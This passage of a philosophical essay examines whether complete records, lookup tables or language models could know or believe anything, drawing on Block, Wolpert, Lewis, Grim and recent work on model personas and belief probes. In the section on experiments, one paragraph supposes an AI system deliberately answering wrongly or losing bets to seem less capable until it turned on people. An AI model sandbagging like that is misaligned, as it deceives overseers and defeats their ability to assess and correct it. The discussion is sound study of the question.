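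*Behaviorism and psychologism* argues against Block that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its internal processes, shows that it isn't intelligent. Daniel Dennett instead suggested that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly without an explosive growth in the amount of searching required. Block points out that this concedes that how a system produces its answers matters.

Suppose someone types that the bridge is down, and later asks how to get into town. The machine tells him to take the ferry. If he then types that he was joking about the bridge, it tells him to drive. It seems to have believed him, drawn a conclusion and changed its mind. Judged by functional role, the machine is a much more promising candidate for having beliefs than the book of all facts.

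But the machine has only its place in the list and a separate stored reply for each thing the person might type next. No state underlies all these answers as a belief would. Suppose a programmer had carelessly written "Drive across the bridge" as the reply to the question about getting into town. If the person had asked instead whether the bridge was open, the machine would still have replied that it was down. When a woman comes to believe that the bridge is open, her answers to both questions change, along with her plans for the afternoon. Changing one of the machine's replies doesn't change the others, just as changing one page of the book doesn't change the next.

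A programmer made the inference from the closed bridge to the ferry, perhaps years before anyone asked. A visitor could learn from the machine how to get into town, but passing on the programmer's conclusion doesn't make the machine a believer. Chalmers worries that some definitions of computation would treat a giant lookup table as equivalent to a human mind, so he requires that the parts of a state interact.

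The machine's size matters even though Block needs it only to be logically possible. Nobody could build a list of 10⁴⁷⁷ conversations, so anything that fits in a room and can talk sensibly about whatever a visitor brings up must use the same stored material to answer many different questions, rather than look up whole conversations.

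## Could any record of the universe be complete, and would it then be omniscient?

It isn't obvious that any record could leave nothing out, as we have supposed the cosmic recorder and the book of all facts do. Block's list of conversations would be too large for the universe to hold. A record of everything that happens has a further problem, because if it is part of the universe, it must also record itself.

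### A universe of ten cells

Imagine a universe made of ten cells, each of which is either on or off. It has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible states. Four of the cells are its record, which has only 2⁴, or 16, possible states. If the laws of this universe allow every combination, each state of the record is compatible with 64 states of the universe, one for each way of setting the other six cells. Even a reader who knows the laws perfectly can only narrow the universe down to 64 possibilities. A different code wouldn't help, because 16 states of the record can't distinguish all 1,024 states of the universe.

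Now suppose the laws force each of the other six cells to match a particular cell in the record. Only 16 universes are then possible, each with its own state of the record, so a reader can work out the whole universe from the four cells. For a record to be complete, any two possible universes must differ in the part that serves as the record, however few universes are possible.

| What the laws allow | Possible universes | Left after reading the record |
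|---|---|---|
| Any combination | 1,024 | 64 |
| Two of the other six cells always match cells in the record | 256 | 16 |
| All six always match cells in the record | 16 | 1 |
| The record is always off, and so are two of the other cells | 16 | 16 |

A part of the universe can therefore be a complete record of the whole only if its state, together with the laws of nature, settles everything else. Deterministic laws do greatly reduce the number of possible histories. If the ten cells change for a thousand moments, there are 10,000 facts about which cell is on when, but at most 1,024 possible histories, because the first moment fixes the rest. A record with 16 states still can't distinguish 1,024 histories. We also have no reason to think that the state of a camera and the laws of nature together fix the position of every grain of dust in other galaxies.

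### A map that contains itself

The American philosopher Josiah Royce imagined a perfect map of England drawn on the ground in England. Since the map is part of England, it must include a picture of itself, which must include a smaller picture of itself, and so on without end.

The series soon stops on real ground. Suppose the country is 500 kilometres wide and the map is 100 metres wide, so everything on it is 5,000 times smaller than life. The map's picture of itself is 2 centimetres wide, and the picture within that is 4 thousandths of a millimetre wide. The next is only a few atoms across, and the one after that would be smaller than an atom.

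Royce didn't think that a map containing itself was contradictory. If the ground were infinitely divisible, the series could go on for ever, and the map could have as many points as the country, just as there are as many even numbers as whole numbers. The counting argument therefore applies only where the number of distinguishable states is finite. (Nor is there anything difficult about matching oneself, since even a rock is a perfect map of itself. The difficulty is in covering everything else too.)

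Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, argues that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. An observer can be any system that takes in information, so the result covers the cosmic recorder. *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) states the central step: if two states of the whole system leave the observer in the same state, the observer can't tell them apart, and at least one such pair exists in any non-trivial case. In classical physics, such pairs exist because the observer has fewer independent ways of varying than the whole system.

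For example, two possible universes might differ only in which way up a pebble lies on a distant planet. If an astronomer, her instruments and her notes are in exactly the same state in both, she can't tell which universe she is in. This reasoning doesn't require the number of states to be finite. Breuer also proves the result for classical and quantum systems, whether they change deterministically or randomly. In quantum physics, it implies that an observer can't measure certain correlations between herself and something outside her.

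The argument assumes that the universe could have been different while the observer stayed the same. This is false in the ten-cell universe where all six outside cells match the record, and there the record is complete. The argument also doesn't show that any particular fact is impossible to record. The astronomer could send a probe to look at the pebble, so that her notes depended on how it was lying. Some other pair of universes would still look the same to her, but another observer might be able to tell those two apart.

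### A question the recorder gets wrong

A record may contain a fact that the person consulting it can't extract. In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) considers what someone can reliably learn by consulting a device that observes, predicts or remembers. In one of his examples, a scientist queries a recorder about the past. He requires that she be able to interpret the answer. If she watches an encrypted video of a falling tree and can't decrypt it, she hasn't observed the fall.

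Let *u* be the whole history of the universe. X(*u*) is how the scientist has set up the device, including the question she has put to it, and Y(*u*) is the device's answer, yes or no. Let Γ(*u*) be whatever she is asking about, such as where a cat was last Tuesday. The device infers Γ if, for every value γ that Γ could have, there is a setup *x* for which

Y(*u*) = yes exactly when Γ(*u*) = γ, in every possible history where X(*u*) = *x*.

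For any place she asks about, she can set up the device so that it is certain to answer correctly. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) applies the same standard to an agent who claims to be able to observe some quantity. If the claim is correct, the agent can answer any question of the form "Is the quantity's value L?"

Wolpert proves that for every such device there is a yes-or-no question whose answer it can't infer. Suppose the recorder answers with a lamp, green for yes and red for no, and the scientist asks whether the lamp will be red when the recorder answers. Either answer is wrong, because green means that the lamp will be red and red means that it won't.

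Forbidding questions about the lamp wouldn't solve the problem, because the same question can be asked about the distant past. If the laws are deterministic, the state of the universe a thousand years ago fixes the colour of the lamp today. Let H be the set of ancient states that lead to a green lamp. The scientist now asks whether the universe was outside H a thousand years ago. If the lamp shows green, the universe was in H, so the correct answer was no. If it shows red, the universe was outside H, so the correct answer was yes. Even an engineer who stored the correct answer in the recorder's memory beforehand couldn't prevent this.

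The proof depends on the device being in the universe it answers questions about, and on its answers having to be certain to be correct. It doesn't depend on chaos, quantum mechanics or limited computing power. Nor does it show that any fact must go unrecorded. The recorder may film its own lamp, and a second machine may report the lamp's colour. Wolpert shows that for any single matter, some possible device can infer it.

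However, two machines can't always make up for each other's failures. Suppose Ann asks her machine whether the lamp on Ben's is green, while Ben asks his whether the lamp on Ann's is red. Ann's machine is right only if the two lamps are the same colour, and Ben's only if they are different colours. So the two machines can't both be infallible about each other, as long as the way Ann sets up her machine doesn't restrict how Ben can set up his.

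Wolpert also considers a universal device, which could infer everything in some collection of matters and emulate every other device there. He proves that there can be at most one, and half-jokingly calls this, together with the result about Ann and Ben, a "monotheism theorem". The same physical device at a later time counts as a different device, so it could be universal only for a moment.

### Predictions that readers can defeat

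The book of all facts covers the future, so people who read it might act in ways that make it false. Suppose Nora reads that she will drink tea at four o'clock. She dislikes being told what to do, so she drinks coffee instead, and the book is wrong.

Karl Popper and the British physicist Donald MacKay both argued that prediction has limits even if everything happens by deterministic laws. Popper argued in 1950 that a calculating machine that obeys classical physics can't predict all of its own future states. MacKay focused on predictions about people. Suppose a scientist works out from the state of Nora's brain that she will drink tea. If she learns of the prediction and believes it, her brain is no longer in the state he based it on. He might find another prediction that would come true if she believed it, but she wouldn't be mistaken to disbelieve it, because her disbelief might make it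 false. MacKay concluded that she is never unconditionally bound to believe a prediction of her choice.

Some predictions are still correct after people learn of them. Suppose 900 people would go to a beach if nobody forecast a crowd, and for every two people in the forecast, one person stays at home. If the forecaster announces 900, only 450 people go. If he announces 600, then 300 stay at home and 600 go, so the forecast is correct. Wolpert criticises an earlier argument for claiming that a prediction can't account for the effect of someone learning it, since engineers have mathematical methods for doing this. But if Nora always does the opposite of what she reads, no prediction of her action can be correct once she has read it.

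Her case shows only that she can't read an accurate prediction of what she will do if she is sure to do the opposite. There may still be a true description of her afternoon. If the book states every fact, it also describes her reading the page, and something will stop her from proving it wrong, perhaps that she has run out of coffee. If nobody opens the book, the sentence about the tea has no effect on what she drinks, and it can be true.

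Nora can't make a record of her past false by reading it, since she can't change what she drank yesterday. The cosmic recorder avoids that problem because it films only what has already happened, but it still can't answer the question about the lamp. An unread record avoids both problems, because nobody reads its predictions and it doesn't answer questions.

### The shopper and the two gods

The counting argument doesn't apply to a record outside the universe. Ten cells outside the ten-cell universe would be enough to record it completely, since the record wouldn't have to include itself. Nobody in the universe could read the book's predictions either. If "universe" means everything there is, the book can't be outside it. But the question Wittgenstein's book raised doesn't depend on how much space the book needs, and we can still ask whether a complete description of everything except the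 book would leave out anything worth knowing.

The philosopher John Perry tells a story about following a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him that he was making a mess. Perry had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he didn't stop and see to his own sack until he realised that he was that shopper.

If Perry had been carrying the book of all facts, he could have read that John Perry was pushing a cart with a torn sack in it. This would have helped him only if he knew that he was John Perry. *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (Lewis 1979) discusses a harder case that Perry invented to show this. Rudolf Lingens has lost his memory and is wandering in the Stanford library. He reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the library, but he still doesn't know that he is Lingens or which aisle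 he is in.

Lingens can overcome this difficulty because he can see where he is. If he reads that only one person in the world is looking at a certain row of green books, and that this person is Rudolf Lingens in aisle five, he can look up, see the books and conclude that he is Lingens. But Lewis points out that he then also relies on a belief he didn't get from reading, that he himself is looking at green books.

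Lewis then imagines two gods who know everything that could be in the book. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, while the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Each knows that there are two such gods and everything else about them, but neither knows which one he is. This would be impossible if a god could identify himself by looking at what is in his hand, but Lewis suggests that they may see every part of their world equally well, and so can't tell which mountain they are looking from.

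Lewis takes a proposition to be a set of possible worlds, the ones in which it is true. The gods know exactly which world they live in, so they know every true proposition. If one of them found out that he lived on the tallest mountain, he would know more than before, but he wouldn't know any more propositions. "There are no more to know," Lewis says. He concludes that the knowledge they lack consists in ascribing a property to oneself, here living on the tallest mountain, rather than in knowing a proposition. Only one of the gods has this property, so neither can tell whether he has it just from knowing which world they live in.

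Some philosophers think that Lingens's problem is not special. A man may know that the evening star is a planet without knowing that the morning star is one, although they are the same object. Perhaps Lingens likewise knows a fact about himself under one name and not under another. Torre and Weber, in *De Se Puzzles and Frege Puzzles*, reply that objective information alone can't solve the problem of self-location. An astronomer can help the man by telling him that the two stars are the same planet. But if a librarian calls out that Rudolf Lingens is in aisle five, the announcement doesn't help Lingens locate himself until he realizes that it is about him.

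### Could a book be lost?

On Lewis's view, the book of all facts is complete even though there is something the two gods don't know. The sentence "I live on the tallest mountain" is true if one god says it and false if the other does, and the book already contains both of those facts. The gods' ignorance shows that someone can have every fact and still not know everything he could know.

A sentence can sometimes help readers locate themselves because of where it is. A map in a park may have a dot marked "You are here". If someone moves the map across the lake, the dot becomes wrong, although nothing on the map has changed. Likewise, the book of all facts could include the sentence "This book is on the top shelf". A reader holding the book could then work out where she was, but only because she already believed she was where the book was.

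The book itself is not ignorant of where it is, because it has no beliefs and so no view of its own position that could be mistaken or unsettled. A god who doesn't know whether he is about to throw manna or thunderbolts does lack something, because he has beliefs about his world but can't place himself in it. Similarly, a walker is lost when she doesn't know where she is on her map. If she leaves the map on a bench, her friends may say that it is lost too, but they mean only that she can't find it.

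So it is better to say that the book has no standpoint than that it is ignorant of one. But this doesn't bring it any closer to omniscience. If omniscience means knowing every true proposition, the two gods are omniscient, despite their ignorance about themselves. The book contains the same propositions but knows none of them.

### Too many truths

Patrick Grim argues that there is no set of all truths. If he is right, no book could contain every truth, whether the book was inside the universe or outside it. Beall (2000) sets out Grim's argument in *A neglected response to the Grim result*.

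Suppose there is a set of all truths, T, and consider its subsets, which are all the collections one could make from its members. Pick any truth, such as that snow is white. For each subset of T, it is either true that the subset contains this truth or true that it doesn't. This gives a different truth for each subset, so T has at least as many members as subsets.

The mathematician Georg Cantor proved that this is impossible, because every set has more subsets than members. A set of three things, for example, has 2³, or eight, subsets, counting the empty one and the one that contains all three. To see that this also holds for infinite sets, suppose we could pair every truth in T with a subset so that no subset is left over. Now collect every truth that doesn't belong to the subset it is paired with. This collection is a subset of T, so some truth must be paired with it. But that truth would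 belong to the collection exactly if it didn't, which is a contradiction.

In an exchange with Alvin Plantinga, the philosopher Grim concludes that there can't be an omniscient being, because what it knew would be a set of all truths, and there is no such set. Plantinga asks why omniscience would require one. Mathematicians accept that there is no set of all sets, but they still make claims about every set. Perhaps an omniscient being could likewise know every truth, even though the truths don't form a set. Catterson (2023), in *Truth without truths*, also denies that the argument rules out omniscience. He argues that being a truth isn't the sort of property that picks out a definite kind of thing, the way being a cat does.

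This objection helps the case for an omniscient god more than the case for an omniscient book. A book's sentences form a set, and so do the truths they state individually. If the truths as a whole don't form a set, the book must leave some of them unstated. It could still imply them, because a single sentence about all sets has a consequence for each one. But a reader would have to work out those consequences herself, like someone who owns a calculator but hasn't yet done the sum.

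Grim's argument against a complete record relies on truths about which collections contain which truths. A book that left those out could still record where every stone fell and what Nora drank at four.

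## Is a trained language model a stored record or a believer?

A trained language model contains far less than the book of all facts, and some of what it contains is wrong. Like the book, it can be stored, in its case as a file of numbers called weights, which determine how the model turns input into output. The weights normally stay the same after training, however many people use the model. But a computer can run the file, which lets people ask the model questions. Whether the model believes anything depends partly on whether "the model" means the file or what happens when a computer runs it.

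### What changes when a model runs

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) explains that the model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers. Some parts of each layer bring in information from earlier tokens, and other parts combine and add to the information already there. The final list gives a probability for every token that could come next. The computer uses these probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again with the same weights to get the next one.

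Suppose the text so far is "Michael Jordan plays". On Beckmann and Butlin's simplified account, the model combines "Michael" with "Jordan", retrieves what the weights associate with that person, and passes it to the position of "plays", so that "basketball" becomes a likely next word. The numbers the computer calculates along the way are called activations. If the text were "Roger Federer plays", the weights would be the same, but the activations would be different and the next word would probably be "tennis".

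Unlike the book, a running model is therefore not static. Each step depends on earlier steps, whereas altering one page of the book doesn't change the next. Between runs, though, the model does no computation, even if a user has only gone to lunch halfway through a conversation.

Someone could print the weights. Meta's Llama 3 70B has about 70 billion of them, which would fill 14 million pages at 5,000 to a page. These pages would be as inert as any others. A person could use them to run the model by hand, but at one multiplication a second, producing a single token would take more than 2,000 years.

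A trained model's stored file is much more like a book than the systems of 2026 are. Those systems can work for hours, use tools such as web browsers, and save notes to read later. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, estimated in May 2026 that one leading model had about a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. When such a system runs a program, gets an error message and corrects the program, it makes the correction because of the message's content.

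### The library view

Some researchers still think language models are best compared to libraries. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald use "bibliotechnism" for the view that language models are cultural technologies, like libraries and printing presses, and have no beliefs, desires or intentions. They developed this view from the work of the psychologist Alison Gopnik.

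*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) argues that large models let people use information that others have accumulated and reorganise it in new ways. It compares the models to a market price, which summarises what many buyers and sellers know without being an agent. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier job applicants.

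In *Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2026), the statistician Cosma Shalizi, one of these co-authors, describes generative AI as the mechanisation of tradition. He quotes the historian Jacques Barzun, who distinguished intelligence from intellect. Intelligence belongs to individuals and dies with them unless they put it into some lasting form. Intellect is "intelligence stored up", as in the alphabet, and a community can hand it down. Like the contents of Popper's libraries, it exists apart from any one thinker, but Barzun adds that only intelligent people could rebuild it if it were destroyed.

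These arguments are persuasive about where a model's content comes from, but people also get most of what they know from others. A girl who reads that Shakespeare was born in 1564 adds nothing to human knowledge, yet she now believes it. So if models have no beliefs, it must be because of what they do with the information.

Farrell and colleagues write that models make things up because they have "no conception of truth and falsity" and just generate text. Humans and other animals, by contrast, act on a changing world and revise their picture of it as evidence comes in. Farrell and colleagues allow that an artificial system might one day do the same, but in March 2025 they thought all existing systems were very far from it. A system that tests and corrects its own code now does some of this, at least while it is running. And making things up doesn't show that a system has no beliefs at all,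 since people with certain memory disorders do it too.

### New sentences from old words

A printing press only copies what someone wrote, but language models often produce sentences that nobody has written before. If these sentences mean something, and the model doesn't mean anything by them, their meaning must come from somewhere else.

Lederman and Mahowald argue that the meaning of a language model's words can come from the text it was trained on. They distinguish basic meaning, which words get directly from someone who uses them, from derivative meaning, which words get by being suitably connected with earlier words. If a page from a biography of Shakespeare blows into a faulty photocopier, the copies still refer to Shakespeare, although nobody meant to make them.

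Copying single words isn't enough to make a sentence meaningful. Suppose a program picks words at random from a library and happens to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564". Each word may keep its meaning, but Lederman and Mahowald judge that the sentence as a whole means nothing, like a sentence formed by wind-blown sand. If a program instead takes that sentence from a biography and swaps the name for another at random, it might print "Plato was born in 1564". This is false, and perhaps nobody has ever written it, but it means something because the program reliably preserves the structure of the original.

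Language models must preserve more than grammar, since a grammatical sentence can be nonsense. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that they preserve intelligibility. They call a string of words intelligible if someone could understand it by following the conventions of the language. Models trained on intelligible text nearly always produce intelligible text, and a model trained on gibberish would produce gibberish. So the sentences models produce can inherit both the meanings of the words and whatever joins the words into an intelligible sentence.

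If this is right, a model could produce a true sentence about something nobody had ever considered, and the sentence would be meaningful even if neither the model nor any person believed it. So fluent, original text is not enough to show that a model believes anything.

### New names for new things

Lederman and Mahowald then raise a problem for the view they have just defended. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, make up a new name for that person, and give some facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre. But if the model did the task properly, nobody had ever used the name for him, so the name can't have inherited this reference from the training text. The problem is greater if a model draws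 a new picture with typed characters and names its parts, because those parts didn't exist before.

On a standard theory, introducing a name requires an intention to use it to refer to something. Defenders of the library view therefore need to find a human whose intentions could meet this requirement.

A language model's words might get their meaning from the people who rated its answers during training, but models that skip this stage also produce apparently meaningful text. The meaning might instead come from the engineers who built the model, just as a thermometer's reading means something because of what its makers intended, even if nobody has ever thought about that temperature. But if two teams built the same model, one as a chatbot and the other only to measure how probable sentences are, it would be odd if only the chatbot's words meant anything. The user doesn't seem necessary either,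 since a random process might happen to produce the same request.

Lederman and Mahowald think the most promising answer is that the reader's interpretation gives the name its meaning. But people can also interpret sounds that aren't words. If a species of frog evolved to make a noise like "rain" only on nights before rain, an English speaker could learn about tomorrow's weather from the frog, but the croak wouldn't be an English word.

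*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* instead defends an answer based on the designers' intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, accept that meaning requires certain intentions, argue that models can't plausibly have them, and conclude that nothing the models produce has literal meaning. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with the compromise that most of the output is meaningful but the new names aren't. They conclude only that the problem is some evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions, because it is easy to solve if models have them.

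GPT-4's introduction of a new name for Robespierre seems to be weak evidence that it has beliefs. Suppose a simple program takes an encyclopedia article about Robespierre and replaces his name throughout with "Marion Starlight". A reader could still work out who the article is about. If the new name refers to Robespierre, then a program without beliefs can introduce a name. If it doesn't, we need some reason besides how the text reads to think that GPT-4's name did. Unlike the simple program, GPT-4 can also answer questions about Marion Starlight that its first text didn't cover, but answering further questions about Robespierre under his own name would be equally good evidence of belief.

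### The case for belief

Interpretationists take this ability seriously. On a version of their view from Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman (2025), quoted in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026), a system has particular beliefs and desires exactly when we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them.

Lederman and Mahowald say that a good explanation of this kind must be accurate, cover a wide range of circumstances, and be easy to use. Suppose we tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history and then ask about Lu. The model may answer that Lu does research, holds office hours and reads French. We can predict such answers by supposing that the model believes what we told it and has some general beliefs about professors. This is far easier than working through billions of multiplications, which would also work in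 principle.

Attributing beliefs to a model can help us predict its answers even when it is wrong. If the model makes up the claim that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can predict that it will place Lu's office in Cambridge. But if its answers about Lu constantly contradicted one another, the supposed belief would no longer help us predict them, and if the same happened on every subject, interpretationists would deny that the model had any beliefs. They can also deny that ELIZA, an early chatbot, has beliefs, even if it fools someone for an hour, because treating it as a list of stored replies better predicts its behaviour, including its mistakes.

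Some philosophers also want to know what is happening inside the system. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, for example, examines both internal representations and dispositions to act.

In 2023 the computer scientist Murray Shanahan and two colleagues described chatbots as playing roles. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to play a sea captain who thinks the Earth is flat. We can predict the replies very well by crediting the captain with this belief, but it would be rash to conclude that the model has it. The helpful assistant that most users meet might be another character. According to Beckmann and Butlin, Shanahan has also suggested that what a model's "I" refers to may vary with the context.

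An interpretationist can reply that an actor has beliefs of her own, which help to explain how she plays a part. She knows where the audience is sitting, for example, even if her character doesn't know there is an audience. But with an actor it is clear who has these beliefs.

### Which thing would be the believer?

Suppose Ines tells a chatbot that her flight has moved from Thursday to Friday. Later she asks which day to book a taxi for, and the answer is Friday. If anything here believes that her flight is on Friday, there are several candidates. The philosopher David Chalmers proposed most of them, and Beckmann and Butlin add the two that involve personas, stable characters a model can adopt.

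| Candidate | What it is | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The design and weights, which every conversation shares | They were the same before Ines mentioned her flight |
| A physical instance | A particular computer running the model | Her messages may go to different computers, each also serving other people |
| A virtual instance | The model as it runs on her conversation, on whatever computers | The company may switch to another model halfway through |
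| A thread | Her whole conversation, even if several models take part | A new model may not share the old one's plans |
| An instance-persona | The part of a virtual instance in which one persona is active | The information about her flight outlasts a change of persona |
| A model-persona | Whatever in the running model produces a given persona in any conversation | It may treat her flight as being on Friday in one conversation and Thursday in another |

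*On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) explains that the weights alone are a poor candidate for a believer because they are just numbers and can't compute anything until a computer uses them. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers concludes that we talk to "quasi-agents" with "quasi-beliefs". He thinks these quasi-agents are threads, which are virtual entities tied to the memory of a conversation.

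Beckmann and Butlin think that switching to a different model brings a different mind. As a model processes a conversation, it stores intermediate results for each token, and later steps draw on them. In Llama 3 70B, the calculation at the 101st token draws on the 100 earlier tokens through 64,000 links, each carrying 128 numbers. These links can carry something like a plan. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", they found a representation of the word "rabbit" in the model before it had started the line. Claude then wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit."

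If another model took over after "His hunger", it would get the words but not the stored results, so it would have to process the text from the beginning and might end the line with "habit" instead. The same model running on another computer would normally have to process the text again too, but it would recreate nearly the same internal states.

This is a good reason to think a plan may not survive a change of model. Ines's flight is different, because she stated the day in the conversation. A new model that read the transcript would probably still answer Friday. If we say the same belief continued, the transcript must have preserved it, much as Otto's notebook preserves his.

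A chatbot's persona can also change during a conversation while the model stays the same. Some users have gradually led chatbots into a persona that claims to be conscious, which Chalmers calls "Aura". Beckmann and Butlin gave one such conversation to Qwen 3 32B and shifted the stored activations from the model's own turns towards the usual assistant persona, without changing the text. They then asked "who are you?" ten times in each condition. The model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time with the original activations, and a "language model" every time with the adjusted ones. The results, which they call preliminary, suggest that the persona depends on stored activations as well as on the words.

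If a new persona means a new believer, it starts with access to everything the old one had taken in, including the day of the flight. Beckmann and Butlin acknowledge that this is a real disadvantage of the instance-persona view. They don't choose between the virtual instance view and the two persona views.

The best candidate for the believer may depend on the belief. A model that treats Vienna as the capital of Austria will do so in nearly every conversation, but it treats Ines's flight as being on Friday only in hers. Smolin and Wilder found a similar mixture when they tested how much opinions vary between runs of the same model. One of their tasks used transcripts of Werewolf, a party game in which players try to find out which of them is secretly the werewolf. They had a model reason several times about whether a certain player was the werewolf, and sampled several separate estimates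 after each piece of reasoning. Across the tasks and the two models they tested, differences between the pieces of reasoning typically accounted for about half of the variation in the estimates for a given case. Estimates that followed one piece of reasoning still usually helped to predict those that followed another, so the runs also had something in common.

### Is an idle model asleep?

The sleeper knows her name while she isn't using it, so someone might say that a model still knows that Vienna is the capital of Austria while nobody is running it. The idle model passes the test we applied to the man in a coma, because the engineer who starts it doesn't have to supply the answer and may never have heard of Vienna. But a diary passes this test too, and that doesn't show that the diary knows anything.

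The sleeper's brain contains both stored information and the machinery that uses it, whereas the file of weights needs a computer. The woman who wakes up is also the same woman who went to sleep. If a believer exists only within a conversation, then before anyone has run the file, there is no believer who could be asleep. On the model-persona view, the same persona could be dormant between conversations in a computer with the model loaded, but a file on a disk in a drawer still wouldn't be a believer.

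A paused conversation is more like a sleeping person. If the system believed before Ines went to lunch that her flight was on Friday, it is hard to see why it would stop believing this while she eats. The woman whose brain was frozen for a century was inactive for much longer. The computer may delete the stored results during lunch and then use the model's weights and the transcript to recreate nearly the same states, whereas nobody could rebuild the woman's brain from a transcript of her conversations.

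### Does knowing require continued learning?

Ines's conversation leaves the model's weights unchanged. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel thinks this matters a great deal for consciousness. In *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025), he argues that we test a theory of consciousness by comparing what the theory predicts from a system's inner workings with what we would infer from the system's behaviour. He then imagines replacing a language model with a lookup table that gives the same replies.

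If a theory implies that the model is conscious but the table isn't, its prediction changes when we swap them, even though the behaviour stays the same. Hoel says this refutes the theory. If the theory implies that both are conscious, he argues, it must depend on behaviour alone, so it could never conflict with the behavioural evidence and is uninformative. He concludes that no testable and informative theory could imply that today's models are conscious. He also assumes that some such theory of consciousness is true, and so concludes that today's models aren't conscious.

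Hoel thinks people can escape this argument because they keep learning. A fixed table can't replace someone who answers the same question differently after an experience. A chatbot also seems to learn during a conversation, but Hoel replies that it gets the whole conversation as input each time. Given the same complete input, it always assigns the same probabilities to what comes next. He doesn't claim that continued learning is enough for consciousness, and he leaves open whether a model might be conscious during training.

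The argument doesn't easily apply to belief. Many philosophers already distinguish a system that stores each reply separately, as Block's machine does, from one in which a single state affects many replies. They think this difference is part of what belief is, so they can accept that two systems with the same outputs differ in what they believe. An interpretationist who judges belief by behaviour alone is explaining what it means to have a belief, and that explanation needn't make predictions that an experiment could refute.

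Knowing something doesn't seem to require the ability to learn things permanently. Suppose Marta has been unable to form lasting memories since an operation in 1990. She can follow a conversation and change her mind during it, but an hour later she will have forgotten it. She still knows that Vienna is the capital of Austria. Hoel could accept this, because Marta's brain changes while she is talking, even if the changes don't last. Beckmann and Butlin mention a similar case from the television series *Pantheon*, in which captors run several copies of an engineer's uploaded mind at once and wipe their memories every day. Each copy still starts work knowing how to program.

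Marta learned about Vienna herself, but if the believer is a conversation, it didn't exist when training set the weights. It would start with beliefs it had never acquired, much as Swampman does. Swampman, though, is right about Davidson's kitchen only by luck. The conversation wouldn't be right about Vienna only by luck, because if the capital of Austria had been Graz, the training text would have been different, and so would the weights.

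The inability to learn matters more for facts that can change. In 1990 Marta knew that her brother lived in Leeds, and she still believes it. If he has never moved, her belief is true, but it is doubtful that she still knows it, because she would believe the same thing if he had left years ago. Similarly, a model whose training ended two years ago may be right about who runs a company only because the company has had the same head since then. A system that checks the company's website can do better. If it saves the answer in a file and relies on that file in later runs, the file plays roughly the same role as Otto's notebook, and someone will have to keep it up to date.

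## What do experiments show about belief and stored knowledge in language models?

When Ines asks which day to book a taxi for and her chatbot says Friday, its answer is evidence of its beliefs only if the answer is sincere. In the discussion of Flint's series, duck_master suggested that an agent knows an abstract fact if it states the fact when asked, or would bet on it at long odds. Flint agreed that bets are a good measure when they are available. But an AI system that wanted to seem less intelligent than it is might give wrong answers on purpose, or even accept losses on its bets, so that people would underestimate it until it turned on them. Flint therefore wanted to look inside a system instead of trusting its outputs, though he admitted that this may be impossible.

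### When an internal state is a belief

Researchers who examine a model's internals often use a probe, a small separate program that predicts whether the model treats a sentence as true. The probe's input is some of the activations that the model produces while processing the sentence, not the sentence itself.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions that an internal state should meet, at least to some degree, before we call it a belief:

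- Accuracy: on subjects where we would expect the model to have true beliefs, most of what the probe finds should be true.
- Coherence: the results should fit together logically and survive rewording. If the model treats "Paris is in France" as true, it should treat "Paris is not in France" as false.
- Uniformity: the same method of decoding should work on every subject.
- Use: the model should rely on the state when it works out what to output.

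A probe's accuracy alone doesn't show that it detects truth. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that seemed to detect truth very well, but none of their sentences contained a negation. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent, about what guessing would achieve. The probes had apparently found something that merely correlated with truth in the original sentences.

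Another team, led by Collin Burns, searched for a coherent pattern instead of an accurate one. Their method also failed when Herrmann and Levinstein reworded the sentences. Coherence isn't enough to identify truth, because many other properties are also roughly coherent, such as being what most Westerners believe.

The book of all facts would meet the first three conditions because its sentences are true, they never contradict one another, and a reader can decode them all in the same way. It would fail only the condition of use. Without that condition, any trace that an outsider could decode would count as a belief, even the traces of an unnoticed visitor in a woman's hair.

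Herrmann and Levinstein count an internal state as a belief only if the model uses it, because they want beliefs to help explain why language models perform so well, and a state the model never uses can't explain that. They also reject the argument that a model can't have beliefs because its training only rewards it for predicting the next word. Natural selection only rewarded our ancestors for leaving descendants, but people still keep track of the truth in many matters, partly because doing so helped our ancestors survive and reproduce.

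### Five definitions of knowledge

Computer scientists have often said that a model knows a fact if it correctly completes a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is". But a model that answers "Berlin" might answer "Hamburg" if the sentence is reworded. To find better standards, *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar et al., 2024) adapts five definitions of knowledge from philosophy to language models.

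| Definition | Philosopher | What it takes for a model to know a fact |
|---|---|---|
| True belief | Crispin Sartwell | It believes the fact and everything that follows from it, and believes nothing that contradicts it |
| Justified true belief | Robert Nozick | It believes the fact, and someone can give a rationale for the belief |
| Knowledge as basic | Timothy Williamson | The fact is in its "knowledge bank" |
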